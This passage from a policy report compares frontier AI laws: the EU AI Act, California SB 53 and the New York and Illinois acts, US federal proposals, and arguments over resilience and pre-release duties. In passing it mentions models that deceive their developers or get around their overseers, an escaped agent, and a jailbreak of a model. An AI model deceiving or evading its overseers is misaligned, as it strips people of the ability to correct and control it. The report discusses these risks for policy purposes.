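| Biological weapons ban, pathogen rules and DNA screening | Silent | Others only | Silent | Silent |
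| EU AI Act incident reports | Developer, arguably | Developer, once someone is seriously harmed | Developer, arguably | Silent |
| State AI incident reports | Silent | Developer, after more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developer, arguably | Silent |

The clearest duties in the table fall on organisations other than the developer, and several apply before anything goes wrong. A telecom company must patch its systems and a laboratory must register its pathogens, whichever model an attacker uses. Most entries that apply to the developer depend on an injury, a disputed definition or a lawsuit. The exception is the export-control letter, which can come before any harm, but officials must first learn what the model can do. They may have to rely on the developer to tell them. In the cryptography case, no published law appears to have required the two companies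 to report what their models had found.

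## What AI-specific laws add, and whether they are needed

A few recent laws bind developers before anyone is hurt, namely the EU AI Act and the frontier AI acts of California, New York and Illinois. Legislators wrote them because they thought older law left something out, so what the laws require is a rough guide to what was missing.

### What the new laws require

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes a model carries such risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add models trained with less. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Systemic risks include large-scale harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the Act also covers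 dangers well short of catastrophe.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information about a model, require access to run its own tests, and tell the developer to reduce a risk. The European Commission's July plan for AI and cybersecurity lists a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as the last step. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

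An authority using NIS2 could at most inspect how a developer protects its systems. Under the AI Act, officials can also examine what the model can do and act on what they find before any harm occurs. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will use them.

The template for the American state laws is *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards they then apply, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and they may not make materially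 false statements about those risks.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check on the developer | The Commission can test the model | Risk summaries sent to the state | Risk summaries sent to the state | Risk summaries, and a yearly independent audit |
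| Can officials seek a model's withdrawal under the law? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European penalty of up to $600 million. A $3 million penalty would be 0.015% of its turnover, although a state could pursue several violations at once.

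New York's RAISE Act changed a good deal before it reached its final form in March. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can issue regulations requiring more reporting. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the audit in Illinois's law as the step that neither of the other states took.

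The state laws go further than the EU's on developers' internal use of their models. The AI Act generally applies to models on the EU market, so the July attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside it. In California, a developer's framework must also cover its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. All three states require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment they make of these internal risks, normally every three months. OpenAI was subject to California's requirement in July. But officials can't use the California act to order a change if a summary alarms them, and the summaries are confidential.

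Employees may prove a better source of information than the summaries. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California and Illinois forbid developers to punish safety staff who report dangers or violations, and in California those staff can sue over retaliation. Nothing in NIS2 or the FDA's rules is aimed at AI company employees who know that a test went badly.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the EU's AI regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

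### The missing standard of safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that none of these laws, nor any other on the books, requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Developers write their own frameworks, and ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

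Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a pathogen. Its newest model can do this for nine steps in ten, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards. The developer has probably complied with California's act if it published that threshold, ran the test and summarised the result honestly.

The Illinois audit wouldn't change this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a text from May, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the result, and requires the auditor to see unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the developer met the act's requirements for frameworks and reports, so the audit can catch a developer that breaks its promises while finding little wrong at one that promised very little.

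Legislators had considered substantive safety standards. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version of New York's act that passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, but the final text dropped the ban. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

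ARI's criticism holds for the state acts but not for all law. The EU Commission can require a developer to do more if the Commission's own tests raise serious concerns, which comes close to judging adequacy. American negligence law also sets a standard, reasonable care, although courts apply it only after an injury. The state acts may make that standard easier to apply, because a jury could compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework and those of its rivals.

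### Washington and the state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up the voluntary testing scheme that OpenAI and others have since had to weigh against the threat of an export letter. The administration had considered something stronger. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, describing a process that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The final order asks developers for early access and directs several departments, along with the NSA and CISA, to take a more active role in managing AI risks.

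CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. A developer can leave its agreement, and CAISI can't stop a release if a model does badly in testing.

The administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but by July 2026 the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York acts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House still wanted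 states to keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

Congress has moved towards a bargain in which federal duties would replace state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. It would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Generally applicable laws would remain in force, so a victim could still sue for negligence.

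The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies two important differences between the draft and the state acts. The draft would require a licensed outside auditor to assess every six months whether a developer's efforts to reduce catastrophic risk were adequate, which no state requires. Its definition of a critical safety incident also doesn't depend on actual harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might have to be reported even though nobody was injured. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers, which the state acts include.

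LawAI thinks Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. ARI opposes any preemption unless the federal standards are mandatory and the government sets them.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight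 but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### Enforce existing law and harden the targets

People who accept that frontier AI is dangerous disagree about whether it needs more AI-specific law. Some would focus on enforcing existing law and strengthening potential targets of attack.

In a 2024 report, *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Governing for Impact, a group that works on federal regulation, argued for enforcing existing law. They reviewed statutes that federal agencies already administer in areas such as work, housing, education and finance, and proposed ways to apply them to AI. For example, an employer's general duty to protect staff from serious hazards applies whether a foreman or a program sets the pace of a production line. These agencies already have inspectors, lawyers and decades of court rulings to draw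 on, which a new AI regulator would start without.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for societal resilience, which they regard as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects.

The best argument for this position is that it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. An attacker can use a downloaded model, or one from a developer in a country that ignores American and European rules. The telecom attack used a Chinese model. An inspector who had made the victims install an available patch and change a default password would have protected the patient records better than any California rule.

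Critics reply that this works best for cyberattacks, and that hardening the targets also costs money. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale tort scholar, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules on the uses of AI can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because they fall on every hospital or employer that wants to use AI. This objection mostly does not apply to resilience, since a hospital needs backups with or without AI. It is stronger against a long list of agency rules on how each industry may use a model.

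### Use existing powers as a stopgap

A second group would use the government's existing powers until Congress acts. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum is the most careful inventory of these powers, and the June letter to Anthropic is the most dramatic example of their use. Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an FDA-style review of AI in May 2023, and three and a half years later there is still no federal statute. Because developers release new models every few months, a poorly fitting power that the government can use now may be more useful than a good law passed after an accident.

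The objection is that officials don't have to explain their decisions when they use these powers, as the June letter showed. ARI considers the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI a de facto licensing scheme, and wants a clear procedure for cases where a model should be held back.

Supporters of a stopgap can answer part of this without Congress. The Commerce Department could publish the model abilities that would trigger a letter, name an official to hear a developer's objections, and prefer milder tools, such as safety conditions in federal contracts. It can't bind its successors, or give itself clear authority over remote use of a model if the statute doesn't.

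The stopgap could become permanent, because officials seldom ask for limits on their own power. Developers may push for written rules instead, since a company that could lose its best product in an evening has good reason to want them. ARI notes that each of the three leading developers has recently published a blueprint for federal legislation.

### Regulate the developer before any harm

A third group wants developers to have duties that apply before harm occurs. Ramakrishnan, who would make negligence the main basis of liability, thinks that lawsuits alone give a company reasons not to look for dangers in its own models. A requirement to test would solve this problem fairly directly, because a company that chose not to look would be breaking the law. Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the June letter, wants Congress to replace such letters with a statute.

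Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is mostly about whom an AI-specific law should cover. They would regulate the company instead of the model. Such laws usually apply to models based on the computation used to train them, and they doubt that this is a good measure of danger. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly after the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which gained its abilities from reinforcement learning and from more computation spent on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

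Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, or restart a failed training run from the middle, and the law has to specify whether that computation counts. If a model above the threshold is used to find a more efficient design, a model built on that design might be just as capable but fall below the threshold. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently. California's act settles some of them by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and it requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

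Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies based on a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development, which they estimate would cover five to ten American firms. The regulator would look at everything a covered company does, whichever model is involved, including how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff.

California, New York and Illinois use computation to identify frontier models and revenue to decide which developers carry the heavier duties. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would be exempt from the framework requirement in all three states, whatever it had built. A trigger based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but not a small team that modifies a powerful downloaded model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach should not be the only one.

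### Whether defenders can keep pace

These groups agree on more than their slogans suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Bommasani, who argues for resilience, was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, which CSIS describes as an argument for transparency and outside testing. They disagree about a few questions of fact and judgment, beginning with how well defenders will cope.

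The case for putting resilience first is that most break-ins are ordinary. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so an organisation that fixes those quickly avoids most break-ins. Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for flaws. However, AISI's results on its hardest simulated network count against putting resilience first. The Commission, though confident in EU cybersecurity law, also admits that AI finds flaws faster than it repairs them.

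Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan observe that organisations are slow to absorb new technology. If a hospital takes years to do so, however, it will also take years to absorb new defences, while a criminal with an AI agent needs nobody's approval. They could reply that criminals have bottlenecks of their own, such as turning stolen data into money, but that is less reassuring about a government that only wants to cause a blackout than it is about fraud.

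Defenders do better with a head start, and Anthropic gave them one by restricting Mythos to organisations that protect computer systems. Resilience in this case depended on the developer's decision to hold the model back. No law required Anthropic to do so, and a rival could have released its model widely.

### Whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards

Most existing law that covers AI developers applies after harm has occurred, which is reasonable for most harms. If a developer's product destroys a company's database, the company can rebuild it and a court can order the developer to pay for the work. Where compensation is enough, preventive rules are harder to justify because they also burden the many developers and products that would never have hurt anyone.

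Compensation can't undo deaths in a pandemic, and medicine takes time to arrive. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, even if the European Commission orders it, so any rule meant for such a model has to apply before its release.

Sceptics argue that the evidence is weakest for the most severe harms. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can take a novice all the way to a biological weapon. This is a good argument against banning models on suspicion but a much weaker one against testing them, because testing is how a government would find out whether they can, and it costs little compared with training.

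The arguments for and against imposing duties before harm occurs are more evenly matched for cyberattacks, because many victims can recover from backups. The case for such duties therefore depends more on biological weapons and loss of control than on hacking, although hacking has produced most of the incidents so far.

### Whether regulators can judge models

Applying a standard of adequate safety takes technical expertise, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that government has enough. They add that researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous tendencies such as deception, and that a model is hardest to assess while it is still in training, when such tendencies may first appear. The EU has the strongest powers but clearly too few people to use them. In its July plan, the Commission concedes that most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere, and it does not expect to set up a European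 evaluation capacity until 2027.

The work of AISI and CAISI is the best evidence on the other side. Both public bodies have tested leading models' hacking ability in enough detail to distinguish between them. But knowing what a model can do is not enough to know whether its safeguards are adequate, as the argument over Fable's jailbreak showed.

Private auditors could add capacity, but ARI believes that no independent market for this work exists yet and that government must do it first. According to CSIS, drafts of both the California and New York acts would have required outside evaluation, but the final versions only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

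Regulating the company partly avoids the problem, because an examiner who can't predict what a model will do can still ask who had the power to delay its release, whether anyone used that power, and what happened to anyone who objected. Bank examiners routinely ask such questions. JPMorgan's trading losses show that a company can have the right departments and still fail, so good answers would be evidence of care but would not guarantee safety.

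### The cost of acting too early

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Two examples support this concern: OpenAI's o1 undermined SB 1047's threshold within weeks of the bill's veto, and the EU's definition of a serious incident, written for single-purpose software, barely fits an escaped agent. A bad rule can also do harm by drawing a small regulator's attention to the wrong companies.

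Supporters of early rules have two replies. First, a law can require a result and leave the method open, as NIS2 does, though this makes it somewhat vague. Second, the government has intervened even without an AI-specific statute. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for 18 days under a law written for exports, and a developer that has to guess what will prompt the next letter has less certainty than it would under a mediocre statute.

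Waiting would be less risky if developers' voluntary commitments held, but ARI's account of the past two years suggests that competition weakens them. Developers sometimes revise early promises because they have learned more, though outsiders can't easily tell those revisions from ones made for convenience. California's act helps a little by requiring developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

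Almost everybody accepts the part of the programme that provides information about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about those risks, and the American Enterprise Institute takes a similar view. ARI would add a power to act on the findings. California's act lets a developer release a model that has done badly in tests, as long as it summarises the results at release.
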